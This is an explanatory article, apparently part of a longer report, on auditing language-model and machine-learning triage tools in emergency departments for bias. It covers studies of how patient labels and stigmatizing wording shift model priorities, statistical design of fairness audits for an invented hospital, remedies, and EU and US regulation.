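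Some of these cues should affect the triage level. The audit of the children's cases classifies race, language, insurance, income and housing as details that should not change the level unless they affect clinical severity. It treats a recent hospital stay, an ambulance crew's advance warning and danger at home as possibly relevant. Zhang's sentences separate the two kinds of detail less clearly. The unfavorable sentence about employment includes the phrase "reports frequent fatigue," which can be a symptom of a heart attack, and the ambulance sentence also includes a delay in finding transportation.

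The children's audit also tested cues about the department. The version of Qwen trained on triage cases chose a less urgent level in 10.5 percent of cases when the added line described a busy night or weekend, compared with 6.5 percent for a weekday. The model may have learned this from nurses' scores, since some nurses downgrade patients when the department is full.

### Tying the change to what happened next

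To find out which changes are harmful, emergency physician Philip Jarrett and colleagues studied patients whose later condition was known (*npj Digital Medicine*, October 2026). *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), a press release from their institution, UT Southwestern, describes the design. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports the main figures.

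The researchers used records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, where only one later deteriorated. Three open-source language models chose which patient in each pair should be seen first. Given only neutral clinical information, each model chose the patient who later deteriorated in well over half of the pairs. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again.

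Because each pair has a right answer, an auditor can separate harmful changes from helpful ones. Suppose a model first chooses correctly in 700 of 1,000 pairs. With the added detail, it switches from the right patient to the wrong one in 90 pairs and from the wrong patient to the right one in 30. An ordinary swap test would give a flip rate of 12 percent. By comparing the choices with the outcomes, the auditor can also see that three quarters of those flips were harmful and that accuracy fell from 70 to 64 percent.

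Describing the patient as a frequent user of the emergency department caused harmful reversals in every model at both hospitals, in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5 percent. These are the highest rates, not averages, and neither report gives the number of helpful reversals. Chance is unlikely to explain the results, because the study ran 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of detail. If they were spread evenly, each combination of detail, model and hospital had about 2,000 comparisons, enough to measure a 9.4 percent rate to within about 1.3 percentage points if the comparisons were independent.

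Ruth's case shows how a psychiatric label could do this. Her second nurse attributed her fast heart rate to worry. If her record listed earlier visits for panic attacks, a model could produce the same explanation, and her symptoms would fit it fairly well. In the children's audit, by contrast, a psychiatric history more often led the untrained Qwen model to choose a more urgent level. The patients, models and tasks all differed, so a hospital can't assume that a label will have the same effect in its own system.

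Adding race, language or insurance to a patient's summary caused no consistent harmful shift. This is reassuring but doesn't show that the models ignored these details, because the test, as Alexander describes it, adds them only to the patient who later deteriorated. Wang's teams of models gave Black patients slightly more urgent levels. If one of Jarrett's models did the same, adding "Black" to the summary of the patient who deteriorated would help that patient, and the test would record no harm. The harm would appear only if the researchers added the word to the other patient's summary and that patient moved ahead of the one who deteriorated. A complete test would add each detail to each patient in turn.

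Deterioration, like any recorded outcome, is an imperfect proxy for urgency, but it is a much better guide to harm than a change in triage level alone.

### From a pair of patients to a waiting room

The models chose between two patients who looked equally sick, which is unlike most choices in a waiting room. If 3 of 100 patients will deteriorate, only about 6 percent of the possible pairs contain exactly one of them. A label is also less likely to change the choice when one patient is plainly sicker than the other.

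In a full queue, though, the same label can count against a patient in several comparisons. Suppose Ruth is waiting with six people who look about as sick as she does, and the label causes her to lose 9.4 percent of her comparisons with them. She will lose about half a place on average. If one physician spends 15 minutes on each patient, she will wait roughly 8 minutes longer on average, though she might lose no places on one evening and several on another.

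Software that builds a queue from pairwise choices must also deal with contradictions. A model might put Ruth ahead of a man with a fever, the man ahead of a woman with a headache, and the woman ahead of Ruth. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured how often three small language models produced such circles when comparing patients from the Boston records. Their measure is

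consistency = 1 − (circular trios found)/(largest possible number of circular trios).

Twenty patients form 1,140 trios, of which at most 330 can be circular. If 5 percent of the trios (57) are circular, consistency is 0.83. In a standard statistical model of a fallible judge, the share of circular trios shrinks quickly as the list gets longer, because most patients are then far apart in rank. For the language models, the share stayed roughly constant.

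The researchers also built each queue twice from different samples of comparisons to check how well the two orders agreed. On the emergency records, LLaMA's comparisons were the least contradictory but produced the least stable queue, while Qwen's were the most contradictory and produced the most stable one. When contradictory comparisons form a circle, a patient's place depends on how the software resolves it. Pokharel and colleagues point out that these checks can't detect a consistent bias. For example, a model that always put frequent visitors last could do well on both.

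### How a clinician words the note

Jarrett's team also compared neutral and stigmatizing descriptions. The stigmatizing version did more harm in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some pairs differ in facts as well as tone. One compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today," so it doesn't isolate the effect of wording. A model that lowers the second patient's priority is still hard to defend, because injecting heroin that day is, if anything, a reason for more concern.

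In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 phrases in each note with language that cast doubt on, blamed or maligned the patient, while trying to keep the medical facts the same. In the sickle cell note, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" They also varied the patient's name, age and other personal details, and gave the notes to nine language models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

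Each model chose among four treatments, which the researchers scored 0, 50, 50 and 100, with higher scores for more comprehensive care. All nine models chose less intensive treatment overall when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence had an effect, and more sentences had a larger one. The wording affected the models' choices far more than the patient's race, sex or age did.

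Some of the rewritten phrases changed the facts. A man who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" becomes one who "frequently overuses" it, and a cautious physician might reasonably give him a smaller dose of another opioid. The language of doubt is therefore the best evidence that wording alone matters, because it mostly replaces a neutral verb with one such as "claims." It also had the largest effect on treatment among the three types of language.

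The study measured treatment choices, not triage levels. But pain ratings also matter at question B of the ESI, and a model that discounts a patient's rating because the record contains the word "insisting" could leave the patient at level 3 when they should be at level 2.

*Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* also describes how clinicians copy stigmatizing phrases into later notes, where more colleagues read them. *Negative Patient Descriptors* documents racial bias in the use of such language. A phrase that one clinician wrote in irritation could therefore affect a patient's triage level years later, and more often for some groups than for others.

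Cleaning up the notes automatically is hard. Huang and colleagues asked the most affected model for each condition to rewrite the note in neutral language before choosing a treatment. This worked less well than having the model reason at greater length, which reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The models seem to have trouble finding the phrases that influence them.

### When a cue predicts risk and reflects poor access to care

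Frequent visits are related to illness, so deleting them from a record is harder to justify than deleting a cue that isn't. In *Frequent Users of Hospital Emergency Departments in Korea Characterized by Claims Data*, 11.6 percent of frequent users died, compared with 3.5 percent of occasional users. Frequent users were also about 12 years older on average, and 32 percent of them had public coverage for people with low incomes, compared with 9 percent of occasional users. In *Characterizing people with frequent emergency department visits and substance use*, a Canadian study, 9.3 percent of the most frequent visitors among people who used substances died, compared with 4.3 percent of less frequent visitors. The most frequent visitors were also more likely to leave against medical advice, and the researchers suggest possible causes such as untreated withdrawal and difficult dealings with staff.

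These figures count deaths per person, but triage concerns a single visit, so they do not establish that a model is wrong to rank frequent visitors lower. Someone who visits often can have a high risk of death over a year even if the risk at most visits is low. If the Korean frequent users had each come five times and the occasional users once, there would have been 2.3 deaths per 100 visits among the frequent users and 3.5 among the occasional users.

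Jarrett's test shows that a label can outweigh signs of danger, but not whether real frequent visitors are at higher or lower risk than other patients who look equally sick. The researchers appear to have added the same labels whatever the patient's real history. To measure that difference in risk, an auditor would need pairs of patients in which one really is a frequent visitor, and would run each pair through the model with the visit history shown and then hidden.

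Suppose there are 1,000 such pairs. The frequent visitor deteriorates in 400 of them and the other patient in 600.

| | History hidden | History shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the frequent visitor deteriorates | 280 of 400 (70%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Right choice when the other patient deteriorates | 420 of 600 (70%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Right choice overall | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |

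The argument for keeping visit history is that it helps the model put the right patient first in 20 more pairs. Hiding it would mean knowingly making worse predictions, which would harm patients through no fault of their own. Visit history can also reveal danger, such as a third visit in a week for worsening chest pain or a recent discharge from the hospital.

The argument for removing the label is that, despite the gain, 40 more frequent visitors who are in danger lose their place. If frequent visitors are at lower risk on an average visit, one reason may be that people without a regular doctor bring minor problems to the emergency department. A frequent visitor with a real emergency would then wait longer because other frequent visitors lack primary care. Frequent users account for 15 to almost 50 percent of emergency visits, according to *Association between mood disorders and frequent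 emergency department use*, so many patients are affected. The label also goes out of date. *Factors associated with persistent high use of emergency departments* suggests that high use is temporary for more than 60 percent of high users, though it found a strong link between high use and living in the most deprived areas.

Outcomes can also mislead if the label has already affected a patient's care. *Effect of charted mental illness on reperfusion therapy in hospitalized patients* cites evidence that heart-attack patients with a recorded mental illness die more often than those without, and suggests that repeated visits may lead staff to dismiss psychiatric patients without a full work-up. In *Depression is associated with longer emergency department length of stay*, a small study of 120 people with heart attacks or unstable angina, Edmondson, Newman and colleagues (2012) found that patients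 with depression stayed longer in the emergency department. A psychiatric history could therefore be a good reason to worry more about a patient with chest pain, but clinicians and models may treat it as a reason to worry less.

The case for removing the cue is stronger when showing it to the model lowers sensitivity for the labeled group, as in the table. A two-point gain in overall accuracy doesn't seem worth that loss. A hospital could still give the model dated facts from the patient's history, such as a discharge nine days ago or two earlier visits for the same pain, and leave out summary labels such as "frequent visitor." It could also let visit or psychiatric history raise a patient's urgency but never lower it. Other patients would wait longer under that rule, possibly much longer where frequent users account for nearly half of all visits.

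## Designing an audit of a triage model

Each of these tests misses failures that another would catch, so a hospital needs several of them, in an order that lets it stop before a faulty tool affects patients. Lakeside, an invented hospital, has 80,000 adult emergency visits a year. White patients make 60 percent of these visits and Black patients make 15 percent, and 2 percent of visits in each group involve critical illness. The hospital is considering a tool with two parts. A language model turns the triage nurse's note into a list of symptoms. A second model uses that list and the patient's age, sex, vital signs and past diagnoses to predict hospital admission, and shows the nurse a recommended ESI level.

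### What to decide before seeing any results

The auditor starts by writing down which decision the tool will change and which resource is scarce when that decision is made. At Lakeside, the decision is who gets the next monitored bed. Suppose the department can promptly find beds for 44 patients a day, 20 percent of its visits, but the tool's standard settings would put 57 patients, or 26 percent, at level 1 or 2. Each day, the department would be 13 beds short, and nurses would have to choose among urgent patients without the tool's help. A test of accuracy alone would not reveal this problem. If Lakeside planned to use the tool only to pick patients for its fast track, the auditor would instead look mainly for sick people sent to an area without monitors.

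The auditor also needs a measure of urgency that is independent of the outcome the tool predicts. This tool predicts admission, so admissions can't be the measure. Intensive-care stays are a poor choice too, because they are all admissions. Lakeside could use time-stamped treatments, as Sax's team did, and add deaths within a week and return visits within two days, which would capture some of the people who went home too early or gave up waiting. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) suggests similar measures for family practices, including clinicians' judgment and emergency visits within 24 to 48 hours.

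Treatments still reflect physicians' habits, so a panel of clinicians should reread some charts without seeing the patient's race or either triage level. A random sample of 600 charts would contain only about 12 critically ill patients. The panel should therefore draw more heavily on patients at levels 3 to 5 who had an abnormal vital sign or came back, and then weight the results to represent all visits. With two readers each spending ten minutes per chart, the review would take 200 hours. It is the best protection against repeating the model's error in the audit, though hospitals will be tempted to skip it.

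Finally, the auditor writes down the groups, measures and tolerances before seeing the results, so that the hospital or vendor can't later choose whichever comparison looks best. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With ten independent comparisons at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent, so the plan should name a few main comparisons and label the rest as exploratory.

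Alamoudi and colleagues propose illustrative thresholds for investigation: a gap in sensitivity of more than 5 percentage points between groups, or a sensitivity below 80 percent in any group. In their invented data, a tool recognizes 90 percent of urgent white patients from the least deprived areas and 69 percent of urgent minority patients from the most deprived areas, a gap of 21 points. Grouping their counts by ethnicity alone gives a gap of 13 points, and grouping them by deprivation alone gives 7, so the audit plan should include some groups defined by more than one characteristic.

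The 80 percent minimum would be hard to apply in an emergency department. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente put only 66 percent of critically ill patients at level 1 or 2, so a tool could improve care for every group and still miss the minimum. Lakeside instead requires that the tool identify at least as many critically ill patients in each group as its nurses do, and that no group's sensitivity be more than 5 percentage points below that of white patients.

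### How many patients the audit needs

Suppose the true sensitivity is 66 percent in one group and 61 percent in another. The number of critically ill patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it is real. Here,

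n = 7.85 × (0.2244 + 0.2379) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,450.

If 2 percent of visits involve critical illness, the audit needs about 72,500 visits per group. The actual share depends on how critical illness is defined. In the data from Sax and colleagues, 1.3 percent of visits led to intensive care, while about 3 percent involved a critical event. At 3 percent, the audit would need about 48,000 visits per group. The 21 departments in their data each had between 28,000 and 130,000 visits a year from all groups combined.

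| Sensitivity in the second group (66% in the first) | Critically ill patients needed per group | Visits needed per group, if 2% are critically ill |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 3,990 | 199,500 |
| 61% | 1,450 | 72,500 |
| 56% | 370 | 18,500 |
| 51% | 166 | 8,300 |

Lakeside sees about 240 critically ill Black patients a year, so it would need six years of records to reach 1,450. Because it has four times as many white patients, the audit needs only about 920 Black patients, or just under four years of records. Adding more white patients would not bring that number below about 750. With a single year of data, the gap would have to be about 10 points for the audit to have an 80 percent chance of finding it.

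A one-year audit that finds "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment. But even if the tool were equally sensitive for both groups, chance would produce a gap of more than 5 points, in either direction, in about one such audit in seven. Lakeside therefore allows three verdicts. The tool passes if the confidence interval rules out a shortfall of more than 5 points. It fails if the measured shortfall is more than 5 points and the interval excludes zero. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the hospital should look for more data, ideally from other hospitals that use the same tool, with patients compared within each hospital.

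Even pooling may not be enough for very small groups. A group that makes up 1 percent of Lakeside's visits has about 16 critically ill patients a year, so one more missed patient lowers the measured sensitivity for that group by 6 percentage points. Statistical models can make such estimates more stable by pulling them toward the average, but this also shrinks the estimate of any real gap. Clinicians should instead reread every missed case in these groups. Alamoudi and colleagues advise treating results for combined groups as exploratory unless they come from large studies at several sites. This advice is statistically sound, but a hospital shouldn't use it to justify ignoring a large gap, which should at least lead to a chart review.

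In the Kaiser Permanente records, 8.5 percent of visits were by patients whose race was "unknown, missing, or other," a category that mixes blank entries with Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients. An auditor should separate the blank entries from the recorded groups. Blank entries may also be more common among the sickest patients, since someone who arrives unconscious can't state their race. The auditor can report sensitivity for patients with no recorded race, then recalculate the main gap under the best and worst assumptions about their race.

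Wrong entries usually make a gap look smaller. Let a be the share of patients recorded as Black who are actually white, and b the share recorded as white who are actually Black. If these mistakes are unrelated to how well triage works,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b).

With a = 10 percent and b = 2.5 percent, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.75 points, and the audit would need about 30 percent more patients to detect it. Asking patients how they identify is better than having a clerk guess.

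### Testing the tool before nurses see it

Lakeside first runs the tool on two years of past visits that were not in its training data, giving it only what was in the record when the nurse assigned the score. Suppose Lakeside gets these results.

| Patients | Critically ill | Recognized by nurses | Recognized by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,920 | 1,267 (66%) | 1,344 (70%) |
| Black | 480 | 307 (64%) | 293 (61%) |
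| Both groups | 2,400 | 1,574 (66%) | 1,637 (68%) |

The tool does better than the nurses overall, but it fails the audit because it has a 9-point gap between Black and white patients (95 percent confidence interval, about 4 to 14). If its predictions are well calibrated against admissions in both groups, the gap probably comes from using admission as the prediction target, as in the earlier example of unequal admissions.

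It is less clear that the tool is worse than the nurses for Black patients. Both scored the same patients, so the comparison depends only on the cases where they disagreed. If the nurses alone recognized 40 Black patients and the tool alone recognized 26, the difference could be due to chance.

A swap test detects a different failure, a recommendation that depends on the patient's stated identity. The auditor has to run it on the whole system. Testing Lakeside's scoring model alone would show no effect of race because that model never receives the patient's race, but the language model reads the full note. Suppose the language model summarizes Ruth's note as "indigestion, anxiety" but lists "chest pressure" when the same note describes a man. The scoring model would then correctly process a bad summary and recommend level 3 for Ruth. As in the earlier swap tests, the auditor should also include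 pairs of identical notes and pairs that differ in a fact that ought to change the level.

Swap tests need far less data than replays. If the result disadvantages women in 4 percent of pairs and men in 2 percent, about 1,140 pairs give an 80 percent chance of detecting the imbalance. But a swap test would not have detected the problem with the admissions target, because both versions of a case would have received the same biased prediction.

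Lakeside sends the tool back. The vendor trains a new version on a different target and replaces the language model with a list of complaints for the nurse to tick. In a new replay, whose outcomes the hospital keeps from the vendor, the tool recognizes 69 percent of critically ill white patients and 67 percent of critically ill Black patients. The verdict is undecided because a shortfall of up to about 7 points for Black patients is still possible with the same numbers of patients. But the tool now does better than the nurses did in both groups, so it seems reasonable to continue.

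Next, the hospital runs the tool silently, so that it scores every new patient but the triage nurses don't see the result. This catches faults in live data that a stored record can hide. Suppose that, when a patient needs an interpreter, the nurse often ticks the complaint list only after the interpreter arrives. If the tool calculates its score before then, the list is still blank and the tool rates these patients as less urgent. The list looks complete in the stored record, so a replay would miss the problem unless the auditor checked when each entry was made.

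Four months of silent running would include only about 80 critically ill Black patients, too few to detect a modest gap in sensitivity, but missing inputs are common enough to show up within days. The main objection to silent running is ethical, because the tool may flag a patient in danger while the nurse, who can't see the flag, leaves that patient at level 4. One compromise is to show a senior nurse only the most extreme scores and report those patients separately.

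### Monitoring overrides and waiting times

After launch, each nurse at Lakeside records a level before the tool's recommendation appears. This takes a few seconds and lets the auditor separate the nurse's judgment from the tool's influence. Suppose the tool recommends moving 100 Black patients and 100 white patients from level 3 to level 2, and nurses accept the advice for 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white patients. The groups then receive unequal levels even though the tool made equal recommendations. An override may be correct, so the auditor should check what happened to the patients whose nurses rejected the advice.

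A low override rate can also be a bad sign, because it may mean that staff rely too much on the model's suggestions. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision-support software calls this tendency automation bias and says it increases when people must act urgently, because they have less time to consider other information.

Waiting times show whether staff call some patients out of turn, and they are easier to monitor than sensitivity. Lakeside has about 20 critically ill Black patients a month, so the sensitivity measured for them each month could move by 20 points in either direction by chance. It might have 200 Black and 800 white patients a month at level 2. If their waits typically vary by about 30 minutes, one month's data would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 7-minute difference in average wait. The hospital should check overrides and waits monthly, and sensitivity perhaps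 once a year.

Once nurses use the tool, it also changes the outcomes that the auditor measures. A patient who moves up to level 2 and gets early treatment may never become critically ill, so the correct warning looks like a false alarm. If the vendor retrains the model on these records, the new version may underestimate the risk to such patients. Hiding the recommendations during randomly chosen weeks would provide a fair comparison, though nurses may remember what they learned from the tool. Where randomization isn't possible, Alamoudi and colleagues recommend comparing trends before and after launch with those at similar sites without the tool. Every new version should go through the replay and swap tests again.

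### What to do when a tool fails

**Changing the target** is the best remedy when the model has learned from unequal care. It requires retraining the model and auditing it again, and the new outcome is usually rarer. At Kaiser Permanente, 12.3 percent of visits ended in admission, so an outcome seen in 2 percent of visits would give the model about a sixth as many positive examples. The main objection is that any other recorded outcome has its own distortions. If the vendor adopts Lakeside's yardstick as the new target, the hospital will need a different yardstick for the next audit.

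**Changing the cut-offs** is quicker but makes more patients compete for the same beds. Suppose Lakeside lowers the original tool's cut-off for level 2 enough to flag another 5 percent of visits by Black and white patients. Sensitivity rises from 61 to 66 percent for Black patients and from 70 to 74 percent for white patients. The tool finds about 50 more critically ill patients a year but flags 3,000 more visits, and the gap shrinks only from 9 points to 8. Lowering the cut-off for Black patients alone would flag 600 more visits, find 12 more critically ill patients and reduce the gap to 4 points.

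Separate cut-offs for Black patients could correct for a score that underestimates their risk, but two patients with the same score could then get different triage levels because of their race. Separate cut-offs are also legally risky in the United States. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, hospitals must not discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of decision-support tools. The rule, as published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), contains no explicit exception for correcting a biased score.

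Another provision forbids treating people differently by sex in a way that causes anyone "more than de minimis harm." A man who waited longer because women had a lower cut-off could argue that he had been harmed in this way. Neither provision mentions cut-offs, so it is unclear whether separate cut-offs are legal, and a hospital should get legal advice before using them. Repairing the target can achieve much of the same effect without sorting patients by race.

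**Changing the inputs** helps when the tool relies on bad or misleading information. Lakeside's complaint list takes a nurse perhaps 30 seconds per patient, or 667 hours a year. Better oximeters and faster access to interpreters would cost money too. Deleting an input costs less, but other inputs may reveal the same information, and the deleted input may have helped protect patients.

**Restricting the tool's use** keeps some of its benefit. Lakeside could switch it off for children, or let it recommend only more urgent levels. The first option would require nurses to follow two procedures, and the second would lengthen the queue for prompt beds. Excluding a group can also be unfair to it. If the tool helps most patients but works poorly for those who need an interpreter, switching it off for them protects them from its errors but leaves them without the better triage everyone else gets.

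A hospital that withdraws the tool loses its investment and any improvement for other patients. The strongest objection to withdrawal is that nurses make mistakes too. If a tool raised sensitivity from 64 to 65 percent for Black patients and from 66 to 75 percent for white patients, it would widen the gap from 2 points to 10, but withdrawing it would help neither group. Restricting or repairing it would be better. Withdrawal makes more sense when a tool does worse than nurses for some group and the vendor can't correct it soon. The hospital should decide in advance who has the authority to order a withdrawal.

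### What the law requires

European and US rules apply to tools like Lakeside's but don't specify which fairness measure to use, how large a gap is acceptable, or how many patients to test.

The EU's AI Act, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain how to apply the Act's high-risk categories. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, their examples include software that prioritizes emergency department patients, even if it performs no formal clinical assessment. Tools for managing appointments are excluded.

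The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July, postponed them from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act, including triage. For AI covered by product-safety laws, including those on medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. A triage tool could fall into both categories. The amendment's preamble explains which approval procedure such a tool should follow, but the passage on dates doesn't address the overlap, so a cautious vendor would prepare for the earlier date.

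Providers of high-risk systems will have to detect, prevent and correct biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The amendment also extends to hospitals an existing permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias in the tools they use. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after launch, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027.

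Older tools may be exempt from these duties for some time. If a vendor lawfully sold or installed at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This could discourage vendors from making the repairs an audit recommends. The preamble doesn't specify whether retraining a model on a new target counts as a significant change, though it presumably does.

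In the United States, the Section 1557 rule applies to hospitals, other health care providers and insurers, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Besides the general ban on discrimination, hospitals have an ongoing duty to make "reasonable efforts" to identify decision-support tools that use inputs measuring race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each such tool, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. This duty covers most triage models because they use age.

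The rule doesn't define reasonable efforts or require any particular test, such as a replay or a swap test. It is also unclear whether inputs that can act as proxies for race, such as insurance or neighborhood, "measure" race. If a tool used only proxies, the hospital might have no specific duty to identify it, but the general ban would still apply. The same regulations also require a qualified human translator to review machine-translated text when accuracy is essential. This would be hard to arrange at a busy triage desk if a tool translated patients' written descriptions of their symptoms.

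The FDA's role depends on whether a triage tool counts as a medical device. Decision-support software for clinicians is exempt only if it meets four criteria. It must work from medical information and must not analyze medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements. It must also support a clinician's decision without dictating it, and let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations.

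Lakeside's tool probably meets the first criterion, because vital signs taken once at a visit generally do not count as a pattern, according to the slides for the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). It probably fails the fourth, because the FDA doesn't consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet it, since the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. The January guidance kept much of the earlier policy, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the change was not a fundamental move toward deregulation.

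The FDA's examples don't include a general emergency triage tool. The closest are software that warns of stroke or sepsis and an algorithm that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient. The agency counts both as devices. It also intends to regulate software that recommends care for acute back pain after an injury, but not software that recommends care for chronic back pain. These examples suggest that a tool recommending ESI levels is a device. But the guidance doesn't define "time-critical" in minutes or hours, so a vendor could argue that choosing between levels 4 and 5 isn't a time-critical decision.

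The guidance recommends that developers describe their data and test results in enough detail for clinicians to see whether relevant groups were included and where performance is untested or highly variable. These recommendations are not binding and are meant for software whose developers want it to qualify for the exemption. If a triage tool is a device, other FDA rules determine which tests are required, and the guidance doesn't set out those rules.
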